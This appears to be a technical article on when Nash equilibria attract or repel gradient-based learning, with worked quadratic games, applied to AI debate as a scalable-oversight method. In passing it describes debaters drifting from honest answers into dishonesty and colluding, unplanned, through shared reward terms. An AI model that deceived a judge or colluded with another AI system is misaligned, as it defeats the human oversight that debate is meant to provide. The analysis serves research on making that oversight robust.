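# Local stability of Nash equilibria under gradient-based learning, and what it means for honest play in debate games

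## Nash equilibria, gradient learning and the test for local stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The definition doesn't cover how players reach an equilibrium or what happens when a small error moves them off it. Those questions belong to the theory of learning in games, and they now matter in practice because machine learning engineers train neural networks against each other by gradient descent. Under such training, some Nash equilibria attract nearby play, others repel it, and some points that attract play are not Nash equilibria.

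In AI safety, local stability matters for debate games, in which AI systems argue about an answer and a judge's verdict sets their rewards. A debate game may have an honest equilibrium, in which the debaters give correct answers. Training never puts them exactly at this equilibrium, because gradients are noisy and steps have a finite size. Local stability determines whether further training keeps two debaters close to the equilibrium once they are near it, or makes small lapses into dishonesty grow.

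### Debate as a training game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, optimal play is honest, and self-play (a system training against itself, as in Go and chess programs) should approximate it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of using AI systems to help people supervise those same systems. Researchers now train language models with debate, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking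 in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Irving and colleagues hoped that some version of gradient descent would find approximate Nash equilibria and that training would be stable around them. They listed this hope separately from the claim about lying. They also described how stability might fail: the agents learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to "dishonest fluctuations". In their experiment, two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge, and with six pixels the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The players did not learn but chose their moves by tree search against a fixed judge, so the result is evidence about what near-optimal play looks like, not about whether learning stays close to it.

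### Equilibria of smooth games

Small errors are possible only if strategies can change by small amounts. We therefore assume that player 1 controls a vector of parameters x₁ and player 2 a vector x₂, such as the weights of two neural networks. The players try to minimise their respective losses, f₁(x₁, x₂) and f₂(x₁, x₂), which are at least twice differentiable. If a player instead maximises a payoff, its loss is the negative of that payoff. The game is zero-sum if f₂ = −f₁.

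A pair (x₁\*, x₂\*) is a Nash equilibrium if f₁(x₁\*, x₂\*) ≤ f₁(x₁, x₂\*) for every alternative x₁, and likewise for player 2. It is a local Nash equilibrium if the inequalities hold for all alternatives in some neighbourhood of x₁\* and x₂\*. With neural networks, a local equilibrium is about the most one can expect to find. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that gradient methods reliably find local optima of complicated functions but not global ones, and that finding global equilibria is harder still. In debate, no debater at a local equilibrium gains by arguing slightly differently, but a debater might still gain by arguing in an entirely different way.

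Checking the inequalities over a whole neighbourhood is usually intractable. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, replaced that check with one on derivatives at a single point. A differential Nash equilibrium is a point that meets two conditions for every player i:

- the gradient of fᵢ with respect to the player's own parameters is zero;
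- the matrix of second derivatives of fᵢ in those same parameters is positive definite, so the player's cost curves strictly upward in every direction in which it can move alone.

Ratliff and colleagues proved that every such point is a strict local Nash equilibrium, where any small unilateral deviation raises the deviator's cost. The converse nearly holds. A local Nash equilibrium must have zero own gradients and no downward own curvature, but the curvature may be exactly zero. This borderline case does not occur in almost all smooth games, but it occurs by construction in some important ones. When a player randomises between a few fixed options, its expected cost is linear in its own probabilities and so has no curvature.

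Most of what follows uses one small zero-sum game with f(x, y) = ½x² + 2xy − ½y², where player 1 picks the number x to minimize f and player 2 picks the number y to maximize it. Player 1's cost is f, and its gradient with respect to x is x + 2y. Player 2's cost is −f, and its gradient with respect to y is y − 2x. Both gradients are zero only at (0, 0), where the second derivative of each player's cost in that player's own variable is 1. The origin is therefore a differential Nash equilibrium.

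### Gradient play and the eigenvalue test

In gradient play every player moves down the gradient of its own cost and treats the others as fixed. Stack the players' own gradients into one vector, ω(x) = (∂f₁/∂x₁, ∂f₂/∂x₂), where x now stands for all the parameters together. With very small steps, learning follows the differential equation

dx/dt = −ω(x).

Gradient learning leaves the players' strategies unchanged at any point x where ω(x) = 0. Every local Nash equilibrium is such a fixed point, but a fixed point need not be an equilibrium of any kind.

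The gap between current play and a fixed point x\* is δ = x − x\*. When δ is small, ω(x\* + δ) is approximately Jδ, where J, the game Jacobian, is the matrix of first derivatives of ω at x\*. Its diagonal blocks hold each player's own curvature, and its off-diagonal blocks measure how a change in one player's parameters alters the other player's gradient. The gap therefore approximately follows the linear equation dδ/dt = −Jδ, whose solutions combine terms of the form e^(−λt), one for each eigenvalue λ of J. If λ = a + bi, the size of its term changes as e^(−at), so the term shrinks when a is positive and grows when a is negative, while rotating at rate b.

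| Eigenvalues of J | Play close to the fixed point |
|---|---|
| All real parts positive | The gap shrinks exponentially, with or without turning |
| At least one real part negative | The gap grows along some direction, and almost every nearby start leads away |
| None negative, at least one exactly zero | The linear equation shows no decay in some direction, and the terms it leaves out decide |
| Only purely imaginary pairs ±bi | Linear play circles the point and never closes in; again the omitted terms decide |

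A fixed point whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts is attracting, or locally asymptotically stable, which means that play starting close enough to the point stays close and converges to it. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) uses the same condition and sign convention. If no eigenvalue has zero real part, the linear equation correctly describes the qualitative behaviour of play in the full game near the point.

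In the example, J has rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1 ± 2i, so play spirals into the origin. Each full turn takes π units of time and reduces the distance to the origin to e^(−π), or about 4%, of its previous value.

For two players with one parameter each, stability can be checked without computing eigenvalues. If J = (a, b; c, d), both eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when the trace a + d and the determinant ad − bc are both positive. The example has trace 2 and determinant 5. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) fully classifies such games using these two conditions.

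Sign conventions differ between papers. Chasnov and colleagues put a minus sign inside the matrix, and work on generative adversarial networks (image generators trained against a network that classifies images as real or generated) often has the players maximise payoffs instead of minimising costs. In both cases attraction requires eigenvalues with negative real parts. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) restates the test in that form. Below, players minimise costs and J always has the sign given here, so positive real parts mean attraction.

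The result of the stability test holds under small errors in the costs. This matters because the costs in a real training game are never known exactly, least of all when they come from a judge. Ratliff and colleagues showed that if J is invertible at a differential Nash equilibrium, a small smooth change to the costs shifts the equilibrium slightly but does not remove it. If the equilibrium attracted play before the change, it still does afterwards.

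### Why play can rotate

With a single learner, ω is the gradient of one function and J is that function's Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter, so all its eigenvalues are real. Ordinary gradient descent with small steps therefore does not circle a minimum.

In a game, the entries on opposite sides of the diagonal of J come from different functions, so they need not match. The upper right block describes how player 2's parameters change the gradient of f₁, and the lower left block describes how player 1's parameters change the gradient of f₂. In a zero-sum game they are opposites, like the entries 2 and −2 in the example. When x rises, player 2 wants a larger y, and when y rises, player 1 wants a smaller x. Each adjustment gives the other player a reason to move again, so x and y circle.

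Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, separated the two kinds of motion by writing J = S + A. The symmetric part is S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and the antisymmetric part is A = ½(J − Jᵀ), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and gradient play descends one shared function. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the mechanics of frictionless systems, because gradient play then conserves a quantity resembling energy.

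What each part does to the gap follows from one line of algebra, which Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, give as

d/dt ½‖δ‖² = −δᵀJδ = −δᵀSδ.

The antisymmetric part A drops out because δᵀAδ is zero for every δ. At any instant, only S changes the distance to the fixed point, while A only rotates play around it. In the example, S is the identity matrix and A = (0, 2; −2, 0), which combine a steady inward pull with a steady rotation.

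If S is positive definite, the distance to the point always shrinks, so the point attracts. The point can also attract when S is positive in some directions and negative in others, as long as every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. In that case, the rotation carries play out of the directions in which the distance grows, so the distance may grow for a while before it shrinks. Attraction therefore depends in general on the eigenvalues of J as a whole, not on S or the rotation alone.

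In a zero-sum game, the opposite off-diagonal blocks cancel in S, leaving only the players' own curvatures, which are all positive definite at a differential Nash equilibrium. Hence every differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game attracts gradient play, as Mazumdar and colleagues proved. Most debate games are zero-sum between the debaters, but the result covers honest play only if each debater's cost curves upward at the honest equilibrium. A judge who is also learning may add a third cost that breaks the zero-sum structure. Outside zero-sum games, a differential Nash equilibrium can repel gradient play, and even in zero-sum games gradient play can be attracted to points that are not equilibria.

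### Finite steps

Actual training takes steps of a definite size. With step size η, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηω(xₜ),

and near a fixed point the gap follows δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηJ)δₜ, where I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the component belonging to the eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The gap dies out if |1 − ηλ| is below 1 for every λ, and grows if any of these numbers exceeds 1. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derive the corresponding limit on the step size. Squaring the condition gives

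1 − 2η Re(λ) + η²|λ|² < 1,

which for positive η simplifies to

η < 2 Re(λ) / |λ|².

The step size must satisfy the smallest of these bounds across all the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue with a negative real part fails the condition at every step size, so smaller steps cannot make a repelling point stable.

For λ = 1 ± 2i, |λ|² = 1 + 4 = 5, so the step size must satisfy η < 2/5 = 0.4. At η = 0.2, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √0.8, about 0.89, which is the fastest convergence possible in this game. At η = 0.4 the factor is exactly 1, and play circles the equilibrium without getting closer. At η = 0.5 the factor is about 1.12, and play spirals away from the equilibrium, although it would converge there with small steps.

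The interaction between the players causes this instability. If player 2 stayed at zero, player 1 would face an ordinary minimisation with eigenvalue 1, and gradient descent would converge for any step size below 2. A step size of 1 would be ideal, since it takes player 1 straight to its best reply. But when both players use that step size at once, (x, y) becomes (−2y, 2x), so the distance from equilibrium doubles with every step.

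Mescheder and colleagues note that as rotation strengthens, meaning the ratio of imaginary to real part grows, the largest safe step shrinks with the square of that ratio, relative to what the real part alone would allow. An eigenvalue pair 1 ± 20i allows steps only up to about 0.005. Even at the best step size, halving the distance to the equilibrium then takes about 555 steps, compared with about six for 1 ± 2i. A point can therefore pass the eigenvalue test and still be practically unreachable at an ordinary learning rate. Using different learning rates for the players also rescales the rows of J, which can change its eigenvalues.

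### What the test leaves open

The eigenvalues describe how gradient play behaves near an equilibrium, but not how large that neighbourhood is. Mahesh and colleagues study a smooth version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter chooses a degree of commitment to the stag. With the costs they picked, there are two attracting differential Nash equilibria, one near the stag and one near the hare, and both hunters do better at the one near the stag. From an even grid of 81 initial commitments, gradient play reached the stag equilibrium 36 times and the hare equilibrium 45 times. Both equilibria pass the local test, so the test cannot predict which one a given run will reach. The same problem would arise in a debate game with an honest and a dishonest attracting equilibrium.

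Training may not reach an equilibrium even if the game has an attracting one. Unlike gradient descent on a single function, gradient play in a game can cycle. Mazumdar and colleagues observe that gradient play in a two-player game can produce the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a permanent cycle, and that in a three-player game it can produce the Lorenz system, which is chaotic. Safety arguments that assume debate training reaches equilibrium therefore need local stability and some further reason to expect convergence.

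Zero eigenvalues raise a different difficulty, because an error in the payoffs too small to notice can then decide where training goes. Ratliff and colleagues use a game between two people, Betty and Sue, who heat adjoining rooms, with costs ½u₁² − u₁u₂ and ½u₂² − u₁u₂. Each wants to match the other's temperature, so every point with u₁ = u₂ is a differential Nash equilibrium. Here J = (1, −1; −1, 1), with eigenvalues 2 and 0. Gradient play brings the two temperatures together but leaves their sum unchanged, so it neither corrects nor amplifies a push along the line of equilibria. Adding a term εu₁ to Betty's cost, with ε nonzero but however small, removes all the equilibria, and play drifts along the old line without end. A penalty for straying from a target temperature T, ½a(u − T)² for each player with a > 0, raises the eigenvalues to 2 + a and a and stops the drift.

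Stability is just as delicate when the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. Letcher and colleagues' minimal example is the zero-sum game with costs xy and −xy. Its J is (0, 1; −1, 0), with eigenvalues ±i, and x² + y² stays constant, so play circles the equilibrium at its starting distance. The equilibrium is neutrally stable, meaning that play that starts close stays close but need not return. Adding kx⁴ to player 1's cost doesn't change J at the origin, but play now spirals inward if k is positive and outward if k is negative. Finite steps also push play outward in the original game, because for λ = ±i the factor |1 − ηλ| is √(1 + η²), which exceeds 1 for every η. With steps of 0.1, the distance grows by half a percent a step, or about 145-fold over a thousand steps.

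This borderline case covers a large class of games. At a mixed equilibrium, where players randomise between options that pay them equally, each player's own curvature is zero. The diagonal of J is therefore zero, and the real parts of its eigenvalues add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) builds on this fact to identify which mixed equilibria are at least neutrally stable. For a class of these equilibria that satisfies a stronger, uniform version of the condition, it shows that a gentler learning rule converges. Under this rule, players shift gradually towards a smoothed best reply, which favours better options without committing to the best, and after T rounds the remaining error is of order 1/√T. Plain gradient play has no such guarantee. In a debate game, an honest equilibrium that depends on a judge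 checking claims at random would be mixed.

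## Quadratic games in which equilibria and attracting points differ

The test for a differential Nash equilibrium uses only the diagonal of the game Jacobian J, while attraction depends on the whole matrix, so a point can have either property without the other. Three games with one parameter per player show this. In each game, both gradients are zero only at the origin. The linear equation for the gap is exact because the costs are quadratic.

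| Game | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Own curvatures | J | Eigenvalues | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 | the negative of player 1's | 1 and 1 | (1, 2; −2, 1) | 1 ± 2i | Nash equilibrium, attracts |
| Runaway | x²/2 + 2xy | y²/2 + 2xy | 1 and 1 | (1, 2; 2, 1) | 3 and −1 | Nash equilibrium, repels |
| Pinned | −x²/2 + 2xy − y² | the negative of player 1's | −1 and 2 | (−1, 2; −2, 2) | (1 ± i√7)/2 | Not an equilibrium, attracts |

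### An equilibrium that repels

In the spiral game, the zero-sum example already worked through, play spirals into the origin. In the runaway game, each player's cost has the same curvature in that player's own variable as in the spiral game, and J differs only in the sign of one entry. If player 2 stays at y = 0, player 1's cost is x²/2, so player 1 does best at x = 0. Likewise, player 2 does best at y = 0 if player 1 stays at x = 0, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium.

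A displacement along the line x = y, which has eigenvalue 3, shrinks as e^(−3t), while one along x = −y, which has eigenvalue −1, grows as e^t. Play that starts at (0.01, 0) has equal components along the two lines. After five units of time, the first component has nearly vanished and the second has grown 148-fold, so play is near (0.74, −0.74).

The difference from the spiral game comes from the best replies. In the runaway game, player 1's best reply to y is x = −2y and player 2's best reply to x is y = −2x. If player 1 strays to 0.01, player 2's best reply is −0.02, and player 1's best reply to that is 0.04, which is further from the origin in the same direction as the original error. In the spiral game, player 2's best reply has the opposite sign, y = 2x. Player 2's best reply to 0.01 is then 0.02, and player 1's best reply to that is −0.04, on the other side of the origin. Gradient play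 with small steps moves only a little towards each best reply, so this reversal brings play back towards the origin.

Both players also gain from leaving the runaway equilibrium together. At the point (s, −s) with s ≠ 0, each player's cost is s²/2 − 2s² = −3s²/2, which is lower than the cost of zero at the origin. A Nash equilibrium rules out gains only from unilateral moves, and here the players make the joint move by following their own gradients, without communicating.

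### An attracting point that is not an equilibrium

In the pinned game, player 1's cost when y = 0 is −x²/2, which falls whichever way player 1 moves from the origin, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. If player 2 stopped learning at y = 0, x would grow as e^t. But when both players learn, the origin attracts, because J has trace 1 and determinant 2.

Player 2's reaction keeps player 1 near the origin. Suppose player 1 has moved to a small positive x while y is still zero. Player 2's best reply is y = x, so player 2 starts to raise y. Player 1's gradient is −x + 2y, which is negative while y is below x/2, so player 1 keeps moving outward. Once y passes x/2, the gradient is positive and player 1 does better by retreating. At the start, y rises at speed 2x while x grows at speed x, so y soon passes x/2 and player 1 turns back. Play then overshoots the origin and spirals in towards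 it. Each full turn takes about 4.75 units of time and reduces the distance from the origin to about 9% of what it was.

If player 2 always played its best reply y = x, player 1's cost would be −x²/2 + 2x² − x² = x²/2, which has its minimum at the origin. The origin is therefore a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, equilibrium, in which the leader chooses its best strategy knowing that the follower will respond optimally. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* that in smooth zero-sum games every local Nash equilibrium is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium, but the reverse does not always hold. Gradient players do not anticipate each other's replies, so player 1 stays near the origin only if player 2 learns fast enough to keep correcting it.

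### Which equilibria gradient play avoids

Mazumdar and colleagues asked whether all equilibria attract gradient play, and whether all attracting points are equilibria, in several classes of smooth games. Their answers below are for differential Nash equilibria and for attracting points whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts.

| Class of game | Does every equilibrium attract? | Is every attracting point an equilibrium? |
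|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| Potential | No | Yes |
| General-sum | No | No |

The runaway game is a potential game. Both players descend the same function, φ = x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2, which has a saddle at the origin. An attracting point of a potential game is a minimum of φ, where φ curves upward in every direction, including each player's own directions, so it is also a Nash equilibrium. But φ can curve upward in each player's own directions and still curve downward in a direction that mixes the two, as it does along x = −y.

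A differential Nash equilibrium cannot repel play in every direction. The trace of J equals both the sum of the players' own curvatures, which are all positive at such an equilibrium, and the sum of the eigenvalues, so at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part. Unless an eigenvalue has zero real part, the equilibrium is either attracting or a strict saddle, which attracts play along some directions and repels it along others.

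Gradient play from a random starting point almost surely avoids converging to an equilibrium that is a strict saddle, even if the point is drawn from an arbitrarily small ball around that equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the starting points from which play converges to a strict saddle form a set of measure zero, assuming that the size of J never exceeds some bound L and that every player's step size is below 1/L. In the runaway game, this set is the line x = y.

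The general proof replaces this line with a surface. By the stable manifold theorem, the points that converge to a saddle without leaving its neighbourhood lie on a surface of lower dimension than the whole space, so they have measure zero. Other starting points may reach that surface later. The limit on the step size makes each update smooth and invertible, so tracing the surface back through any number of updates still gives a set of measure zero.

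A second theorem extends the conclusion to players who see only a noisy, unbiased estimate of their gradient, provided that the noise has finite variance and a component in every direction, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and play stays bounded. In the runaway game, such noise pushes play off the line x = y even if it starts there. Play can still move away slowly. A displacement of one millionth along x = −y takes about 14 units of time to grow to one, and a training run that stops before then would appear to have converged.

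Attracting points that are not equilibria are no more exotic. For zero-sum games, Mazumdar and colleagues give the family

f(x₁, x₂) = (a/2)x₁² + bx₁x₂ + (c/2)x₂²,

in which player 1 minimises f and player 2 maximises it. If c is positive, player 2's cost curves downward, so the origin is not an equilibrium. It nevertheless attracts play if a > c, which makes the trace positive, and b² > ac, which makes the determinant positive. The pinned game belongs to this family with the players exchanged and a = 2, b = −2 and c = 1. Since all the conditions are strict inequalities, a small change in the costs does not remove the attracting point.

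### Why equilibria of zero-sum games attract

Recall that a differential Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game attracts because the interaction blocks cancel in S, the symmetric part of J. Written out for J = (C₁, B; −Bᵀ, C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are the players' own curvature matrices, the cross terms v₁ᵀBv₂ and −v₂ᵀBᵀv₁ cancel and leave

vᵀJv = v₁ᵀC₁v₁ + v₂ᵀC₂v₂ > 0

for every nonzero vector v = (v₁, v₂). In a sequel to their work on games with one parameter per player, Chasnov and colleagues extend the result to players who learn at different speeds.

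The theorem requires strict upward curvature, which a local Nash equilibrium might lack. Nearly all smooth games have this curvature at their local Nash equilibria, but that result does not automatically apply to zero-sum games, which are a negligible fraction of smooth games. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All' Zero-Sum Continuous Games* (2020) proves the same result for nearly all zero-sum games. Mixed equilibria remain an exception because each player's objective has no curvature in that player's own strategy.

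The argument fails in general-sum games because the two interaction blocks come from unrelated costs and need not cancel, which can leave S with a nonzero off-diagonal block P = ½(J₁₂ + J₂₁ᵀ). In the runaway game, P = 2, and v = (1, −1) gives vᵀJv = 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. The pinned game shows why the theorem has no converse. Its cross terms cancel, but S has diagonal entries −1 and 2, so the distance to the origin grows whenever x² > 2y². Rotation keeps carrying play out of that region, and all the eigenvalues of J have positive real parts even though S is not positive definite.

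### How much shared interest makes an equilibrium repel

For games with one parameter per player, Chasnov and colleagues express both properties through four numbers. With J = (a, b; c, d) and costs minimised, these are

- m = (a + d)/2, the average own curvature;
- h = (a − d)/2, half the difference between the own curvatures;
- p = (b + c)/2, the part of the interaction in which the players' interests coincide;
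- z = (b − c)/2, the part in which their interests are opposed.

The eigenvalues are m ± √(h² + p² − z²). A fixed point is a differential Nash equilibrium exactly when m > |h|, and it is attracting exactly when m > 0 and m² + z² > h² + p². In the spiral game, m = 1, z = 2 and h = p = 0, so the fixed point is both an equilibrium and attracting. In the runaway game, m = 1, p = 2 and h = z = 0. The fixed point is an equilibrium but is not attracting, because m² + z² = 1 is less than h² + p² = 4. In the pinned game, m = ½, h = −3/2, p = 0 and z = 2. The fixed point is not an equilibrium, because m < |h|, but it is attracting, because m² + z² = 4.25 is greater than h² + p² = 2.25.

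At an equilibrium, m² − h² equals ad, the product of the own curvatures. The condition for attraction then becomes

p² < ad + z².

Shared interest between the players works against stability, while each player's own curvature and opposition between the players support it. Opposition helps stabilize Nash equilibria, but it also creates attractors that are not Nash equilibria. In the pinned game, the interaction has strength 2, and the origin would no longer attract play if that strength were below √2.

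Two examples by Chasnov and colleagues show the same contrast with two parameters per player. In a zero-sum game, player 1's cost curves downward in one direction, so the origin is not an equilibrium, but it attracts play if the interaction strength exceeds √2. In a potential game where each player's cost curves upward in every direction of that player's own parameters, the origin is an equilibrium but repels play when the interaction strength exceeds 2√3.

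Their bounds on the eigenvalues of zero-sum games apply to any number of parameters. Real eigenvalues lie between the smallest and largest own curvature of either player. For complex eigenvalues, the real part lies between the average of the two players' smallest curvatures and the average of their largest, and the imaginary part is at most the size of the interaction. A stronger interaction can therefore make play rotate arbitrarily fast, but it cannot move play toward the equilibrium faster than the players' own curvatures allow.

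In general-sum games with many parameters, p becomes the matrix P. If the square of P's largest singular value is less than the product of the players' smallest own curvatures, S is positive definite and the equilibrium attracts, however strong the opposed part of the interaction is. Chasnov and colleagues prove this for potential games. At equal learning rates it also holds for all two-player games, because the opposed part does not enter S. Chasnov and colleagues also show that, roughly, the equilibrium is unstable if S has directions of growth and the rotation linking them to directions of decay is too weak to carry play out of them.

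Balduzzi and colleagues avoid the mismatch with a stricter definition, which calls a fixed point stable if S has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in a neighbourhood of it. Each player's own curvature matrix is a diagonal block of S, so it cannot have a negative eigenvalue either, and every stable point is therefore a local Nash equilibrium. In both the runaway and pinned games, S has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude such points from their analysis, so the origin is neither stable nor unstable under their definition in either game. The definition also counts the origin of the game with costs xy and −xy as stable, although play only circles it. In the longer version of the work, Letcher and colleagues treat stable fixed points and local Nash equilibria as separate solution concepts.

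### How often policy gradient avoids an equilibrium

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) looks for repelling equilibria in randomly generated games, since hand-picked games do not show how common such equilibria are. In a linear-quadratic game, several players control one system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the players' inputs. Each player is penalized for squared deviations of the state from zero and for its own squared effort, summed over time. Control theorists can compute the Nash equilibria of these games directly, so the games are a useful test for policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy's parameters along the gradient of its expected reward.

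The experiment used two players and a state of two numbers. Each player's input was a linear function of the state with two adjustable coefficients, so J was 4 × 4. For each setting of the cost and input parameters, the researchers generated 1,000 system matrices, sampling each entry uniformly between 0 and 1. They computed the Nash equilibrium of each game, evaluated J there by automatic differentiation, and checked the signs of the eigenvalues' real parts.

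Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids. The share peaked at about 250 games in 1,000 when the penalty on player 2's effort was roughly 35 times the penalty on player 1's. When player 2's input acted on only one of the two state variables, at least 5% of the games had such an equilibrium at every penalty setting tested. In a further series, the researchers varied how player 2's input acted on the other state variable and found no such games. These two findings are hard to reconcile, since the further series covered a range around the earlier setting and used penalties from the same region. The frequencies are therefore better read as evidence that repelling equilibria are easy to find in this family than as precise rates.

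Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every fixed point of policy gradient in these games is a Nash equilibrium, so the games have no attracting points that are not equilibria. If a game's only equilibrium repels play, policy gradient cannot settle on fixed policies. The researchers ran two such games with a step size of 0.05, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In both, play moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a permanent cycle, and the players' average policies over time did not match the equilibrium either.

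The repulsion was much stronger in the first game than in the second. The most negative eigenvalue in the first was −0.21, so a small displacement doubles in about 66 steps. In the second, the real part of the unstable pair was only −0.01, so doubling takes roughly 1,400 steps and such an equilibrium could look stable for a long time.

Zero-sum linear-quadratic games are exempt, as the general theorem requires, and have stronger guarantees. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves global, not just local, convergence to the Nash equilibrium when one player leads and the other follows. The linear-quadratic results support the same division as the runaway and spiral games. They bear indirectly on debate between language models, because the systems have four parameters and random dynamics, and nobody has measured J for a language-model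 debate in this way.

### Algorithms that reach only Nash equilibria

Non-Nash attractors result from how the players learn, so a different learning rule can remove them, but several modified rules do not. Mescheder and colleagues' consensus optimisation adds λJᵀω to the gradient vector ω, and Balduzzi and colleagues' symplectic gradient adjustment adds λAᵀω, where A is the antisymmetric part of J and λ sets the strength of the correction. Both are meant to damp rotation. In the pinned game, the origin still attracts play under both rules for every λ > 0, because the trace and determinant of the modified Jacobian remain positive. For the symplectic adjustment, the trace is 1 + 8λ and the determinant is 2 + 8λ².

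Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, found the same failure in a similar game and proposed a rule without it for zero-sum games, called local symplectic surgery. In simplified form, play follows

dx/dt = −½(ω + JᵀJ⁻¹ω),

where x again stands for all the parameters together. Near a fixed point ω is approximately Jδ, so the second term is approximately Jᵀδ and the gap follows dδ/dt = −½(J + Jᵀ)δ = −Sδ. The rule removes the rotation and leaves only the symmetric part. In a zero-sum game S consists of the players' own curvatures and nothing else, so a fixed point attracts exactly when it is a differential Nash equilibrium. In the spiral game play now moves straight to the origin. In the pinned game x grows as e^t, because player 2's reaction no longer counters player 1's incentive to leave.

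Local symplectic surgery does not fix the runaway game. J is already symmetric there, so the correction equals ω and the equilibrium still repels play. The rule addresses false attractors in zero-sum games. Fixing a repelling equilibrium requires changing the rewards or using a different kind of rule.

Inverting J would be impractical for neural networks, whose Jacobian has as many rows and columns as there are parameters. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry instead update an auxiliary vector at a faster rate, which gradually approximates the required correction. Each step then needs only products of J or Jᵀ with a vector, which automatic differentiation computes without building the matrix. The computation per step is of the same order as for consensus optimisation and the symplectic adjustment, but more than for plain gradient play. The guarantee is also only local, so play may still enter a cycle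 elsewhere. In a game without a local Nash equilibrium, such as the pinned game, it may diverge.

In a two-parameter test game with four attracting points, three of them Nash equilibria, plain gradient play reached any of the four, depending on where it started, while the new rule reached only the three equilibria. The researchers also trained small generative adversarial networks to reproduce eight clusters of points. The new rule recovered the clusters from all three starting configurations they showed, and gradient play from one. This suggests that the method can work with neural networks, but three runs on a toy problem are weak evidence about large models.

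Gupta and colleagues guaranteed a convergence rate for a discrete-time method whose attracting points are exactly the strict local Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game. Near one of these equilibria, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. They know of only two earlier methods that select Nash equilibria in this way, local symplectic surgery and one that exploits curvature directly, and neither had a guaranteed rate. To achieve this rate, their method uses the full second-derivative matrix and solves a linear system at each step.

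Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that such corrections require. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) develops a low-rank version of the symplectic adjustment, but its convergence analysis covers only equilibria in the interior of the strategy space. This excludes an honest equilibrium where the probability of lying is exactly zero.

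### Zero-sum debates and added rewards

In a zero-sum debate before a fixed judge, an honest equilibrium with strict upward curvature cannot behave like the one in the runaway game.

Zero-sum rewards do not rule out the situation in the pinned game. Training might settle at a point where one debater would gain from a slight change in its arguments, and stays there only because its opponent quickly learns to exploit the change. The arguments for debate concern optimal play, so they do not cover such a point, whether the answers given there are honest or dishonest. If the answers are honest, their honesty depends on the opponent's continued learning, and if a developer froze one debater and kept training the other, the one still training could drift into dishonesty. A developer can also test for an equilibrium by freezing one debater at the point where joint training settled and briefly training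 the other from there. If the trained debater's win rate rises, that point was not an equilibrium.

Developers may also add reward terms that break the zero-sum structure, and the effect depends on whether a term links the two debaters. A penalty that depends only on a debater's own parameters changes that debater's own curvature but leaves the interaction blocks opposite, so an equilibrium of the modified game still attracts if both own curvatures are positive. A bonus given to both debaters for something they produce jointly, such as a transcript that the judge rates as clear, adds to P and can make the equilibrium repel.

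The spiral game shows how large such a term must be to make an equilibrium repel play. Adding sxy to both players' costs changes J to (1, 2 + s; s − 2, 1), with determinant 5 − s². The origin remains a Nash equilibrium for every s, but it repels play once |s| exceeds √5, or about 2.24. The opposed interaction has strength 2, so the shared term must outweigh the competition before this happens. Beyond the threshold, both players can gain together. With s = 3, for example, both players' costs fall along the line on which play moves away from the origin. In a debate, this would amount to collusion that neither debater planned.

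Adding a term to one debater's reward can have the same effect. If only player 1's cost gains a term kxy, the determinant becomes 5 + 2k, and the equilibrium repels play when k is below −2.5. The added term then outweighs player 1's original interaction term, 2xy, so player 1 wants to move in the same direction as player 2.

With many parameters, a strong contest over the verdict does not guarantee the same margin, because debaters may compete strongly over the facts and hardly at all over style or length. Competition then does little to counteract a shared reward that acts on style. If the debaters' own curvatures in those directions are also small, a weak shared reward is enough to make play leave the equilibrium.

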